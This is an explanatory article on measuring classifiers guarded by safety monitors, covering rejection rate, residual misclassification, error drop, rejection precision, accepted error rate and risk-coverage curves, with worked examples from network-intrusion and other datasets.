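# Measuring a classifier with a safety monitor: rejection rate, residual misclassification and the drop in errors

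## What a monitored classifier does and the four outcomes it can produce

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one class out of a fixed set. For example, it might name the road sign in a picture from a car's camera, or label a record of network traffic as "normal" or "attack". Most classifiers today are built with machine learning. Developers collect examples, usually labeled with the correct class, and an algorithm uses them to build a model that can label new inputs. Classifiers are usually measured by their accuracy (α), the share of test inputs they label correctly. The misclassification probability (ε) is the share they label incorrectly, so α + ε = 1.

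Every classifier makes some mistakes on a hard problem. Where a wrong label could injure someone or let an intruder into a network, engineers can add a monitor, a second component that checks each prediction and decides whether to pass it on. Many papers call this a "safety monitor" or "safety wrapper". The classifier and its monitor together form a monitored classifier. When the monitor withholds a prediction, this is called a rejection, though some papers use "omission" or "abstention".

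When a monitor can reject a classifier's answers, accuracy alone no longer determines the error rate. An ordinary classifier that is right 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, but if a monitored classifier delivers a right answer 90% of the time, the other 10% could be errors, rejections or any mixture of the two. Whether they are errors or rejections matters a great deal in a car or a hospital.

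### Why a classifier always answers

A classifier always returns a label because of the way it picks one. *Design, framework and benchmark of safety monitors for black-box classifiers* (Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. For each input, the classifier computes one number per class and returns the class with the largest number. In most classifiers these numbers are probabilities that add up to 1. One of the numbers is always the largest, so the procedure yields a label for any input, even a photograph of a cow given to a road-sign classifier. The largest probability may be barely more than half with two classes, or barely more than a tenth with ten. *Ensembling Uncertainty Measures to Improve Safety of Black-Box Classifiers* (Zoppi, Ceccarelli and Bondavalli, 2023) compares choosing a label in such cases to placing a bet, and notes that accuracy may drop sharply.

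An obvious remedy is to reject a prediction when its winning probability is low. *Fail-Controlled Classifiers* (Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example in which a classifier labels a piece of network traffic "normal" with probability 0.91 and "attack" with probability 0.09. A monitor that requires a probability of at least 0.99 rejects this prediction, while one that requires 0.9 or 0.7 accepts it.

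A threshold of this kind takes almost no computation to run, but it depends on the classifier giving lower probabilities to its wrong answers, and often it doesn't. Some neural networks give very high probabilities to their answers on inputs that look nothing like their training data. The decision trees that Khokhar and colleagues tested in 2025 gave every answer a probability of 1, right or wrong, so a threshold could not separate the right answers from the wrong ones.

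For this reason, many monitors gather other evidence. In the general design described in the 2026 article by Khokhar and colleagues, the monitor receives the original input along with the classifier's probabilities and chosen label. It can also run the classifier again on other inputs. It computes one or more measures of uncertainty from this evidence and reduces them to a yes or a no. The label goes on to the surrounding system only if the result is yes.

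One measure finds the training examples closest to the new input, runs the classifier on each of them, and counts how many get the same label as the new input. A low count means that the classifier's label changes between nearby inputs. Another measure uses a separate neural network trained to compress and rebuild typical inputs. If the rebuilt version differs a lot from the original, the input is probably unlike anything in the training data, and the classifier is more likely to mislabel it.

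Neither measure needs access to the inside of the classifier, so it can be treated as a black box. A monitor of this kind can stop a wrong label but cannot replace it with the right one.

### From wrong outputs to missing outputs

The reasoning behind monitors is older than their use on machine learning and comes from dependable computing, the branch of engineering concerned with systems that people must be able to rely on. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) collected the field's main definitions, with dependability as the general concept and reliability, availability and safety among its attributes. The related slides, *Dependability and its Threats* (Avižienis, Laprie and Randell), define dependability as the "ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted". In these definitions, a service failure occurs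 when the delivered service departs from correct service. The "user" of the service is another system, which for a road-sign classifier might be the software that sets the car's speed.

A classifier can fail its user in two ways: a content failure is a wrong output, and an omission failure is a missing one. A monitor that replaces content failures with omission failures still leaves the user without the correct label, but it makes the failure easy to detect, either with a timer or through an explicit "rejected" signal. The surrounding system can then start a procedure that its designers prepared in advance. It can't do this for an undetected wrong label, which has the same form as a correct one and arrives at the same time, with nothing to reveal the mistake.

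Railway equipment already works on this principle. The 2024 conference paper *Fail-Controlled Classifiers*, by Zoppi, Khokhar and colleagues, describes how sensors, actuators and communication channels exchange messages in regular cycles. If a component sends no messages for many cycles in a row, the railway system treats it as faulty and can move to a safe state. An ordinary classifier fits badly into this scheme because it keeps producing labels at the normal rate, however bad they are.

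Medicine has a similar case, in which people take over rather than machinery. *KinyaMed* (2026) describes software for sorting patients by urgency from text in Kinyarwanda, the language of Rwanda. If no model is loaded, or the model cannot classify or takes too long, the software returns an error with instructions for staff to assess the patient by hand, and it writes nothing to the queue. An earlier build fell back on a keyword matcher, which caught only a small minority of the critical cases in a test set and sent most of the others to the routine queue with a confident message. (The exact rates cannot be reproduced because the developers never saved the script that produced them.) The developers removed the matcher on the grounds that "nobody triages a patient the system has already triaged". Unlike an error message, a wrong answer therefore removes the human check that would have caught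 it. No model had yet passed the developers' own acceptance test, so this is not evidence that the software can sort patients well.

Zoppi and colleagues use the term fail-controlled classifier for a software component that can classify correctly, misclassify, or omit its output. Ideally, it would omit all the wrong outputs and no others. A classifier that always either answers correctly or omits its output would be a fail-omission classifier. That is also the goal for a fail-controlled classifier, but the definition allows for errors that get past the monitor, and real fail-controlled classifiers do let some through.

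Whether a rejection is harmless depends on what the rest of the system can do without the classifier's answer. A car's camera takes many pictures of a road sign as the car approaches, so if the monitor rejects the reading of one picture, a later and closer one may give a clear result. The rejection does no harm as long as the correct reading comes early enough for the car to brake or steer. Meanwhile, the car can check its position against GPS data or alert the driver. Rejections are more disruptive in pedestrian detection, where they will probably trigger emergency braking. This is unpleasant if nobody is in the road, but still better than driving on when the classifier has missed a pedestrian.

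An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so a rejection must not trigger a routine that shuts equipment down. Khokhar and colleagues (2025) conclude that the system has to handle or tolerate the missing answer while it keeps running, so its designers need to provide a fallback. A monitor that rejects often may therefore suit the railway but not the aircraft, even if its measured figures are the same in both.

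### The four outcomes

Each input has one of four possible outcomes, because the classifier's prediction is either right or wrong and the monitor either passes it on or rejects it. Zoppi and colleagues arranged the probabilities of these outcomes in a table in 2023, and the group's later papers keep the table almost unchanged.

| | Prediction right | Prediction wrong | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed on | αw | εw | 1 − φ |
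| Rejected | φc | φm | φ |
| Sum | α | ε | 1 |

The delivered accuracy, αw, is the probability that a prediction is correct and reaches the user. The residual misclassification probability, εw, is the probability that a prediction is wrong and still reaches the user, where it can do harm. The probability that the monitor rejects a correct prediction, which is a false alarm, is φc, and the probability that it successfully rejects a misclassification is φm. The rejection probability, φ, is the sum of φc and φm.

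The sums follow from the way the monitor works. The classifier makes its prediction first, and that settles the column. The monitor then settles the row. It can move a prediction from the upper row to the lower one, but it cannot move anything sideways, because it never turns a wrong label into a right one. The column totals α and ε are therefore the same with and without a monitor, and three equations hold:

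- αw = α − φc
- εw = ε − φm
- φ = φc + φm

Therefore, αw can never exceed α. In 2025, Khokhar and colleagues built a design that did raise the number of correct answers, but the equations above do not apply to it because it replaces answers as well as blocking them. In this design, a further classifier takes the outputs of several monitored classifiers and gives its own answer, and it can learn that a rejection by the others usually indicates an anomaly.

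All four probabilities in the table are shares of all inputs. A residual misclassification probability (εw) of 0.025 means that 25 of every 1,000 inputs lead to a wrong label that reaches the user. The user receives fewer than 1,000 labels for those inputs, so more than 2.5% of the labels received are wrong.

Because the four cells add up to 1, any three independent figures determine the whole table. Papers often report only ε, εw and φ, so the reader has to calculate the rest.

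### A network intrusion detector, per 1,000 predictions

In 2025 experiments, Khokhar and colleagues trained a random forest, a classifier that combines the outputs of many decision trees, to tell normal network traffic from attacks. They used CICIDS18, a public collection of traffic records, and deliberately included kinds of attack in the test that were missing from the training data. They also added a safety wrapper that checked the forest's inputs and output probabilities. They report ε = 0.123 for the forest alone, and εw = 0.025 and φ = 0.223 for the forest with the wrapper.

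Out of 1,000 predictions, the forest gets 877 right and 123 wrong. The wrapper accepts 25 of the 123 errors, so it rejects the other 98. It rejects 223 predictions in all, so the other 125 it rejects are right. That leaves 877 − 125 = 752 right answers for the user.

| | Prediction right | Prediction wrong | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed on | 752 | 25 | 777 |
| Rejected | 125 | 98 | 223 |
| Sum | 877 | 123 | 1,000 |

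Over 1,000 predictions, adding the wrapper to the forest cuts the wrong answers that reach the user from 123 to 25, a drop of about four fifths. It also lowers the share of right answers delivered from 87.7% to 75.2%, so the forest does better without the wrapper if accuracy is the only measure. The reduction in errors may well matter more than the lost accuracy for a network whose owner mainly fears attacks labelled "normal", or operators chasing alarms over harmless traffic.

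The trouble with accuracy goes deeper than this one wrapper. It shows up when the same forest gets different monitors, three of them imaginary:

| Monitor | Right, passed on | Wrong, passed on | Right, rejected | Wrong, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One that rejects nothing | 877 | 123 | 0 | 0 |
| The wrapper in the experiment | 752 | 25 | 125 | 98 |
| A perfect one | 877 | 0 | 0 | 123 |
| One that rejects everything | 0 | 0 | 877 | 123 |

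A perfect monitor would reject every error and no correct answer, yet the delivered accuracy would still be 87.7%, the same as the forest achieves with a monitor that does nothing. A monitor that rejects even one correct answer would score lower. Counting only the errors that get through is no better, because a monitor that rejects everything would score as well as a perfect one while leaving the user with no answers.

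So an evaluation has to take rejections into account as well. In this network, the analyst or slower program that handles them would receive 223 of every 1,000 cases, including 125 that the forest had classified correctly. Khokhar and colleagues call this "far from optimal" and warn that the lower error rate may not justify the rejections.

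## The case for reporting error reduction together with rejection precision

A University of Florence research group that includes Tommaso Zoppi, Andrea Ceccarelli, Andrea Bondavalli and Fahad Ahmed Khokhar scores a monitored classifier with two ratios. The error drop measures the monitor's benefit as the share of the classifier's errors that it removes. The rejection precision is the share of the monitor's rejections that were useful because the classifier was wrong.

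### Trust without perfect accuracy

Khokhar and colleagues (2026) define trust as accepted dependence, in which one system relies on another and accepts the effect on its own dependability. A dependable system avoids failures that are more frequent or more severe than its users can accept. A component can meet both definitions without being right every time. Surgeons, pilots and train drivers all make mistakes, yet people trust them with critical decisions because they are good enough. Khokhar and colleagues conclude that "trust does not imply correctness" and call the pursuit of a perfectly correct classifier "a waste of time and resources". Bondavalli's (2024) slides for a meeting on dependable computing similarly recommend using mechanisms that control how a classifier fails rather than pursuing perfect accuracy.

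Suppose a system can tolerate one wrong label in every 100,000 inputs. A classifier without a monitor would need 99.999% accuracy. A monitored classifier could meet the same limit with only 80% accuracy, as long as the monitor misses at most one in 20,000 of the classifier's errors and the surrounding system can cope with the rejections. That is a very demanding requirement for the monitor, so the argument moves the difficulty from the classifier to the monitor.

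The 2024 conference paper by Zoppi, Khokhar and colleagues compares rejecting a prediction to leaving a question blank on a school test that deducts marks for wrong answers. An unsure pupil may do better to leave a question blank, but a pupil who leaves every question blank earns nothing. The group therefore wants one figure for the errors avoided and another for the quality of the rejections.

The argument depends on whether failures are rarer than an acceptable limit, which is an absolute frequency, but the error drop is a relative measure. The safety wrapper on the random forest in the previous section removes four fifths of the forest's errors, but 25 of every 1,000 inputs still lead to a wrong label. The error drop shows how much the monitor contributed, but a network operator deciding whether to trust the system also needs the residual misclassification probability, εw.

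### From four probabilities to two ratios

When Zoppi and colleagues introduced the table of outcomes in 2023, they gave no names to the two ratios, but they did plot φm/φ for eight classifiers on four datasets. (The caption of that chart misprints the ratio as φc/φ, which would be the share of rejections that were right.)

They used the chart to discuss a decision tree on UNSW, a network traffic dataset. The monitor halved the tree's errors, but only 60% of its rejections were errors, and the share of right answers delivered fell from 0.852 to 0.802. These figures are consistent. The tree's ε is 1 − 0.852 = 0.148, so halving the errors gives φm = 0.074. The drop in right answers gives φc = 0.852 − 0.802 = 0.050. The monitor therefore rejects 0.074 + 0.050 = 0.124 of all predictions, and 0.074/0.124 ≈ 60% of those rejections are errors.

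The 2024 conference paper named both ratios, as "ε drop" and "φm ratio", and the later papers kept the definitions. In 2026, Khokhar and colleagues added the standard names for measures of a detector, calling φm/φ the monitor's precision and the error drop its "coverage, recall or sensitivity". The name "coverage" can be confusing, because much of the machine-learning literature on rejection uses it for the share of predictions passed on, 1 − φ. A monitor that rejects everything has a coverage of 1 in the first sense and 0 in the second.

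The error drop compares the errors that reach the user with and without the monitor:

error drop = (ε − εw)/ε = φm/ε

The two forms are equal because εw = ε − φm. The other ratio has the same numerator and a different denominator:

rejection precision = φm/φ

The error drop is the probability that the monitor rejects a prediction, given that the prediction is wrong. Rejection precision is the probability that a prediction is wrong, given that the monitor rejects it.

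In the random forest example, the wrapper caught 98 of 123 errors with 223 rejections. The error drop is 98/123, or about 0.80, and the rejection precision is 98/223, or about 0.44. Khokhar and colleagues (2025) report 0.793 and 0.439, which they calculated from unrounded figures. A precision of 0.44 means the wrapper rejects about 1.3 correct answers for each error it catches.

The safest way to calculate both ratios is from counts of the four outcomes. The sample code in the 2023 and 2026 papers calculates φ as a percentage and subtracts it from 1 to find εw, which gives a large negative number for most monitors.

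### Why neither ratio works alone

A monitor that rejects everything removes every error, so its error drop is 1. Its rejection precision is only ε, the classifier's error rate, because it rejects correct and wrong predictions alike. At the other extreme, a monitor that rejects only one prediction, which is certain to be wrong, has a precision of 1. With the random forest, it would stop only one of the 123 errors in 1,000 predictions, an error drop of 0.008.

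Some real monitors come close to these extremes. For the 2024 paper, Zoppi, Khokhar and colleagues tried eight monitors on each of three classifiers: a random forest, XGBoost (which also combines many decision trees) and logistic regression (a simpler statistical method). Some monitors rejected a prediction when the classifier's highest probability fell below a threshold. The fixed threshold was 0.8. The experimenters set the adjusted threshold separately for each classifier, to reject about 15% of a separate validation set. Other monitors used an input checker, a second model that tests whether an input resembles the training data. The safety wrappers combined the two and rejected a prediction if it failed either check.

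The table shows four of the results on CICIDS18, the intrusion data from the earlier example. All figures are percentages.

| Classifier and monitor | ε | φ | εw | Error drop | Rejection precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, fixed threshold | 12.32 | 0.02 | 12.31 | 0.11 | 57.14 |
| Random forest, adjusted threshold | 12.33 | 9.71 | 3.90 | 68.36 | 86.88 |
| Random forest, wrapper with adjusted threshold | 12.33 | 24.45 | 2.25 | 81.80 | 41.26 |
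| Logistic regression, wrapper with fixed threshold | 24.47 | 76.10 | 1.08 | 95.59 | 30.73 |

The fixed threshold on XGBoost ranks above both wrappers on rejection precision alone, although it lets through almost 99.9% of the errors. Its precision of 57.14% is four sevenths, which suggests that it comes from only a few rejections. The wrapper on logistic regression ranks first on error drop alone, but it rejects three quarters of the traffic.

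The Florence group (Khokhar and colleagues, 2025) advises researchers who want fewer misclassifications to maximize the error drop first, and then make sure that the precision is "high enough". This order makes sense when an undetected error does far more harm than a rejection. But the group gives no number for "high enough", and the choice between the two random forest monitors in the table depends on that number.

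Both monitors use the same threshold, and the wrapper adds an input checker to it. The wrapper therefore rejects every prediction that the threshold rejects, and the difference between the two rows comes from the checker. Per 1,000 predictions, the checker adds about 147 rejections, of which about 17 are errors and 130 are right answers, so only about 11% of the added rejections are useful. The wrapper's overall precision of 41% doesn't show this, because it averages the checker's added rejections with the threshold's, which are much more precise. A designer deciding whether to add a check needs to know the precision of the rejections it adds.

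### What the four outcomes imply

Several useful relations follow from the table of outcomes. The first compares how often the monitor rejects with how often the classifier is wrong. Since φ = φm + φc and ε = φm + εw, subtracting one from the other removes φm:

φ − ε = φc − εw

If the rejection probability φ equals the misclassification probability ε, the number of false alarms equals the number of missed errors. A perfect monitor meets this condition because both numbers are zero, but a monitor can also meet it when both are large.

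Two results from 2025 show that a monitor's rejection rate can be close to the classifier's error rate even when many of the rejected predictions are correct. Khokhar and colleagues combined a decision tree with an input checker and tested them on records from MetroPT, a control system with air and oil leaks. The error rate without the monitor (ε) and the rejection rate (φ) were both 0.126. The error drop was 0.997 and the precision was 0.995, so the monitor rejected nearly all the errors and very few correct predictions. On ARANCINO, a dataset of software errors, the same combination had similarly close rates, with ε at 0.063 and φ at 0.066. But the residual misclassification (εw) was 0.021, so a third of the errors got through, and more than a third of the rejected predictions were correct.

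Khokhar and colleagues (2026) noticed the same pattern with TabNet, a neural network for tabular data, on the UNSW traffic. They conclude that many of the rejections were unnecessary, because the bars for ε and φ in their chart are equal while εw is well above zero. The equation gives the exact amount of unnecessary rejection, since φc must equal εw when ε and φ are equal.

A second relation limits both ratios. The rejected errors are part of the rejections and also part of the errors, so φm cannot exceed the smaller of φ and ε. Therefore:

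- if φ is smaller than ε, the error drop cannot exceed φ/ε
- if φ is larger than ε, the rejection precision cannot exceed ε/φ

Both ratios can reach 1 only if φ equals ε. The wrapper on the random forest rejects 223 predictions in 1,000 when only 123 are wrong, so its precision could be at most 0.55. Its actual precision of 0.44 is about 80% of that limit. That percentage is also its error drop, because precision divided by its limit always equals the error drop when φ exceeds ε. A low precision can therefore come from rejecting too many predictions, even if the monitor finds most of the errors.

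The same limit applies when the classifier's errors cause a high rejection rate. In 2023, Zoppi and colleagues reported a monitor on logistic regression that let no errors through on SDN20, another set of network traffic, but rejected 22.64% of the predictions. They describe this rate as undesirable but unavoidable, because the classifier was wrong 22.63% of the time and a monitor can stop every error only by rejecting all of those predictions. The monitor unnecessarily rejected only about one in every 10,000 predictions.

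Finally, ε, φ and the error drop are enough to rebuild the whole table:

- φm = error drop × ε
- εw = ε − φm
- φc = φ − φm
- αw = 1 − ε − φc

For the random forest with the adjusted threshold, ε is 12.33%, φ is 9.71% and the error drop is 68.36%. This gives φm = 8.43%, εw = 3.90%, φc = 1.28% and αw = 86.39%. The monitor removes about two thirds of the errors and lowers accuracy by just over one percentage point.

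The two ratios do not determine the table, because dividing the error drop by the precision gives only φ/ε, not φ or ε individually. An error drop of 0.8 and a precision of 0.4 could describe a classifier that is wrong on 100 inputs in 1,000, with a monitor that rejects 200 and misses 20 errors. They could also describe a classifier that is wrong on 10 inputs in 1,000, with a monitor that rejects 20 and misses 2 errors. A published result should therefore include ε and φ as well.

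Without φ, even a large error drop is hard to interpret. In the 2026 article by Khokhar and colleagues, a monitor reduced the misclassification probability of AlexNet, an image classifier, from 0.1669 to 0.0328 on pictures of food, an error drop of 80%. The article shows the rejection probability only as a bar in a chart. The limit on φm implies that the monitor rejected at least 13.4% of the pictures, but readers cannot calculate the exact share from the numbers in the text.

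### Comparison with random rejection

Any monitor that rejects some errors lowers εw, even if it chooses predictions at random. Random rejection therefore makes a natural baseline. Suppose a monitor ignores the input and the prediction, and rejects each one with probability φ. Whether the prediction is wrong has no effect on whether the monitor rejects it, so on average φm = φ × ε. Putting this into the two ratios gives:

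- error drop = φε/ε = φ
- rejection precision = φε/φ = ε

A monitor that rejects 22.3% of the random forest's predictions at random will remove about 22.3% of the errors, and about 12.3% of its rejections will be errors. Per 1,000 predictions, it would reject about 27 errors and 196 correct predictions. The real wrapper rejects 98 errors and 125 correct predictions, so its error reduction and rejection precision are both about 3.6 times what random rejection would achieve.

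The two ratios always agree on this comparison. Both have φm as their numerator, so:

error drop/φ = rejection precision/ε

A monitor that beats chance on either error reduction or rejection precision must also beat it on the other, and by the same factor. It beats chance on both whenever it rejects a larger share of the wrong predictions than of the right ones. The wrapper on the random forest rejects 80% of the wrong predictions and 14% of the right ones.

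The factor is less useful when the rejection probability is high. The wrapper on logistic regression rejects 76.10% of the predictions and removes 95.59% of the errors, which is only 1.26 times as many as random rejection at the same rate would remove. But no monitor with that rejection rate could score above 1.31, because it cannot remove more than 100% of the errors. Comparing the errors that remain is more informative. Random rejection at the same rate would leave wrong labels on 5.85% of inputs, and the wrapper leaves them on 1.08%. The wrapper clearly distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, but it rejects so many predictions that few systems could use it.

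The baseline also affects how to interpret some of the Florence results. In the 2024 paper, Zoppi, Khokhar and colleagues observe that on CICIDS18 their monitors always reduce the number of misclassifications, while rejecting some predictions. Any monitor that rejects at least one error does this, because εw = ε − φm. Rejecting predictions by coin toss would also lower εw, so a fall in εw is no evidence that a monitor can recognize errors.

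Some of the monitors removed fewer errors than random rejection would have. On the MetroPT data, the adjusted threshold on XGBoost rejected 12.79% of predictions and removed 9.06% of the errors, while random rejection at the same rate would have removed 12.79%. The rejection precision was 8.91%, compared with 12.57% by chance. The threshold rejects the predictions with the lowest probabilities, so in this case the classifier gave low probabilities to its right answers more often than to its wrong ones. On CICIDS18, both of the input checkers tried with logistic regression also did slightly worse than chance. Each rejected about 23% of the predictions and removed about 22% of the errors.

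### A monitor that makes the accepted answers worse

The clearest failure appears in the 2025 results. Khokhar and colleagues tested naive Bayes, a simple classifier that estimates the probability of each class as if the features of the input were independent of one another. They paired it with an input checker called "ET", short for Extra Trees, which combines many randomized decision trees. On CICIDS18 they report ε = 0.269, εw = 0.253, φ = 0.222, an error drop of 0.058 and a rejection precision of 0.070. Per 1,000 predictions, the outcomes are:

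| | Prediction right | Prediction wrong | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed on | 525 | 253 | 778 |
| Rejected | 206 | 16 | 222 |
| Sum | 731 | 269 | 1,000 |

The monitor rejects 222 predictions, only 16 of which are wrong, and leaves 253 errors. Rejecting 222 predictions at random would catch about 60 errors and leave about 209. The error reduction and the rejection precision are each about a quarter of their chance values, which are 0.222 for error reduction and 0.269 for precision. The monitor rejects 28% of the correct predictions and 6% of the wrong ones.

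εw has improved from 0.269 to 0.253, but the user now receives only 778 labels, and 253 of them are wrong. The accepted error rate, which is the share of delivered labels that are wrong, is 32.5%, compared with 26.9% without the monitor. A user who acts on a label is therefore more likely to be acting on a mistake than with naive Bayes alone.

Every monitor that does worse than chance raises the error rate among the answers it accepts. Random rejection removes right and wrong answers in proportion, so it leaves that rate at ε. A worse-than-chance monitor removes fewer wrong answers than random rejection of the same number of answers, so a larger share of the accepted answers are wrong.

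The input checker can be useful. It rejected the same share of inputs, 0.222, when the main classifier was a decision tree, but with a precision of 0.441. With naive Bayes on MetroPT, it removed 66.5% of the errors by rejecting 12.6% of the predictions, more than five times what random rejection would be expected to remove. On CICIDS18, however, naive Bayes had labeled most of the rejected inputs correctly. A reader would miss this by looking only at the fall in εw, and would have to compare the two ratios with φ and ε to see it.

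### When a ratio has no value

If a monitor rejects nothing, φ and φm are both zero. The error drop is then correctly 0, but the rejection precision is 0/0, which is undefined. This happened in the 2025 experiments when Khokhar and colleagues applied a threshold of 0.8 to a decision tree that gave every answer a probability of 1. Their table prints the precision as 0.000. Read literally, this would mean that every rejection was a mistake, when there were no rejections. It would also lower any average of precision over several monitors. Printing a dash or "not defined" would avoid both problems.

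Precision is also unreliable when the monitor rejects only a few predictions. On MetroPT, the 2024 paper reports a precision for the fixed threshold of 7.69% (one thirteenth) with the random forest and 16.67% (one sixth) with XGBoost. In each case, the monitor rejected no more than 0.05% of the predictions. One more rejected error could change either figure a great deal, so the number of rejections should be reported alongside precision.

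The error drop is undefined if the classifier makes no errors on the test, since ε is then zero. Any rejection must be a false alarm, so the precision is 0 however rare the rejections are. In that case φ is the most informative figure, because it equals the accuracy lost by using the monitor.

A monitor that stops every error causes no such difficulty, because its error drop is 1. The definitions from 2024 onward require εw > 0, which would rule this case out, but the 2023 definition allows zero. The 2026 article by Khokhar and colleagues also reports εw = 0 for logistic regression on SDN20, so the stricter condition is probably a mistake.

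## The case for the error rate among accepted outputs

A security analyst who receives the label "normal" for a record of network traffic has to decide whether to ignore the record. To decide, the analyst needs to know how often the labels they receive are wrong. The residual misclassification probability, εw, comes close to measuring this, but it is a share of all inputs, including those for which the analyst received no label. The error drop and the rejection precision do not help much, because they describe the monitor.

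This figure is central to research on selective classification, the study of machine learning classifiers with an option to reject. Chow wrote about this option for character recognition in 1957. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) credits the usual way of plotting errors against rejections to a 2010 article by El-Yaniv and Wiener. Geifman and El-Yaniv applied selective classification to deep neural networks in 2017.

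### Coverage and the accepted error rate

Coverage is the share of predictions that the monitor passes on, 1 − φ. The accepted error rate is the share of those predictions that are wrong:

accepted error rate = εw/(1 − φ)

Most of the literature calls the error rate among accepted outputs "selective risk". *SCRIB*, a 2022 paper on medical classifiers by Lin, Glass and colleagues, follows Geifman and El-Yaniv in defining it as the probability that a label is wrong, given that the system has returned a single label.

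For the random forest with the safety wrapper, the accepted error rate is 25/777, or 3.2%, compared with 12.3% for the forest alone.

The accepted error rate is never lower than εw, because coverage cannot exceed 1. The two are almost equal when the monitor rejects few inputs. At a coverage of one half, the accepted error rate is twice εw, and at one tenth it is ten times εw.

An accepted error rate means little without the coverage, which is the share of predictions the monitor accepts. A monitor that accepts one correct prediction out of 1,000 and rejects the rest has an accepted error rate of 0. If it rejects everything, the rate is 0/0, which is undefined. Designers therefore tend to fix one of the two figures and improve the other. In Geifman and El-Yaniv's method, the user sets a limit on the accepted error rate, and the software uses validation data to find a confidence threshold that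 meets it, with a statistical guarantee.

### Two wrappers in opposite order

The accepted error rate and εw can rank two systems differently. In their 2025 experiments on CICIDS18 network traffic, Khokhar and colleagues also put a safety wrapper on logistic regression. The table compares the wrapped logistic regression with the wrapped random forest, per 1,000 predictions.

| | Wrapped logistic regression | Wrapped random forest |
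|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 761 | 223 |
| Passed on | 239 | 777 |
| Right, passed on | 228 | 752 |
| Wrong, passed on | 11 | 25 |
| εw | 0.011 | 0.025 |
| Accepted error rate | 4.6% | 3.2% |

Logistic regression sends the user fewer than half as many wrong labels. Yet each label it does send is more likely to be wrong. (The less rounded figures in the group's 2024 paper give 4.5% instead of 4.6%, which does not change the order.)

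The two measures rank the classifiers in opposite orders because εw is the product of the coverage and the accepted error rate. This product is 0.239 × 0.046 = 0.011 for logistic regression and 0.777 × 0.032 = 0.025 for the forest. At equal coverage, the two measures would rank any two systems the same way.

The right measure depends on whether the number of records or the number of accepted labels is fixed. A network produces the same traffic whichever system its owner installs, so εw suits an owner who wants to know how many wrong labels will enter the logs each day. Logistic regression is better by that measure, provided that someone can handle the 761 records it rejects in every 1,000. The accepted error rate suits an analyst who has just received a label, or anyone who needs a certain number of labels. To deliver 777 labels, logistic regression would have to process about 3,250 records,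 and about 36 of the labels would be wrong, compared with 25 from the forest.

There is also a reason to distrust the lower εw in this case. Suppose we discard the wrapped forest's accepted labels at random until 239 remain. About 3.2% of them, or about 8 labels, will still be wrong. Logistic regression has 11 wrong labels at the same coverage, so the forest with random rejection is better on both measures. Random rejection lowers only εw, so a low accepted error rate is harder to obtain by accident.

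The accepted error rate is still an average over all the accepted labels, so it can hide large differences between classes. If a monitor accepts 900 "normal" labels, 9 of them wrong, and 100 "attack" labels, 21 of them wrong, the accepted error rate is 3%, but 21% of the "attack" labels an analyst sees are wrong.

Lin and colleagues raise a related objection from medicine. A stage of light sleep called N1 is hard to recognize in brain recordings and is of great interest to doctors. A monitor tuned only for a low overall error rate will reject N1 cases far more often than the easy stages. Their method sets a separate limit for each true class, and in their tests the error rates came 35% to 88% closer to the chosen limits than with earlier methods. The analyst still needs something different, an error rate for each label received, but both measures require the evaluator to count errors class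 by class.

### The risk-coverage curve

Many monitors calculate a confidence score and compare it with a threshold. Moving the threshold changes both the coverage and the error rate among accepted outputs, and a risk-coverage curve shows all the combinations.

For example, a classifier might label ten inputs and get three wrong. The evaluator sorts the predictions from most to least confident, which puts the errors in second, ninth and tenth place. The evaluator then accepts only the first prediction, then the first two, and so on, and calculates the error rates at each step.

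| Predictions accepted | Latest one added | Coverage | Accepted error rate | εw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.1 | 0/1 = 0 | 0 |
| 2 | wrong | 0.2 | 1/2 = 0.500 | 0.1 |
| 3 | right | 0.3 | 1/3 = 0.333 | 0.1 |
| 4 | right | 0.4 | 1/4 = 0.250 | 0.1 |
| 5 | right | 0.5 | 1/5 = 0.200 | 0.1 |
| 6 | right | 0.6 | 1/6 = 0.167 | 0.1 |
| 7 | right | 0.7 | 1/7 = 0.143 | 0.1 |
| 8 | right | 0.8 | 1/8 = 0.125 | 0.1 |
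| 9 | wrong | 0.9 | 2/9 = 0.222 | 0.2 |
| 10 | wrong | 1.0 | 3/10 = 0.300 | 0.3 |

Plotting the fourth column against the third gives the curve. It jumps to 50% at the second prediction, falls slowly to 12.5% as more correct predictions are accepted, and rises to 30% at the end. The last point is always the classifier's error rate, ε, because nothing is rejected at full coverage. A user who can accept an error rate of 15% would choose a coverage of 0.8, the highest coverage that stays under that limit.

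It helps to compare this curve with those for random and ideal confidence scores. Random scores would on average give a flat line at 30%, which *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a study of software that identifies molecules from mass spectra, uses as its baseline. Ideal scores would place the three errors last, so the accepted error rate would stay at zero up to a coverage of 0.7.

The order of predictions with equal scores is arbitrary, so *ShiftGuard* (2026), a paper on image classification, averages over every possible order. The decision trees that gave every answer a probability of 1 have all their predictions tied, so under this rule their curve is the flat line of random rejection.

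### The area under the curve

To compare many confidence scores, researchers usually reduce each curve to one number, the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). For a finite test, the AURC is the average of the error rates among accepted outputs at every step, as in the formula in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026). In the example, the ten rates add up to 2.24, so the AURC is 0.224. Lower values are better, and random scores would give 0.300 on average and ideal scores 0.065.

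*When should we trust the annotation?* uses these two limits to rescale the area, so that 0 is ideal and 1 is no better than chance:

relative AURC = (AURC − ideal AURC)/(random AURC − ideal AURC)

For the ten predictions this is (0.224 − 0.065)/(0.300 − 0.065), or about 0.68. Most of the possible improvement over chance is missing, mainly because the prediction ranked second is wrong.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) criticise the AURC in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, but they accept the error rate among accepted outputs as a measure for a system with a fixed threshold. A patient whose scan the system has accepted can reasonably ask how often accepted scans get a wrong diagnosis. They object to averaging this rate over all thresholds, as the AURC does. Before anyone has chosen a threshold, they argue, an evaluator should ask how likely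 any input is to end in an undetected error, whether or not the system would later reject it.

They therefore replace the accepted error rate with the probability that a prediction is both wrong and accepted. They call this "generalized risk", and it is the same quantity as εw. The area under its curve, the AUGRC, is the average of εw over all coverages. In the example, it is 0.120, the average of the table's last column.

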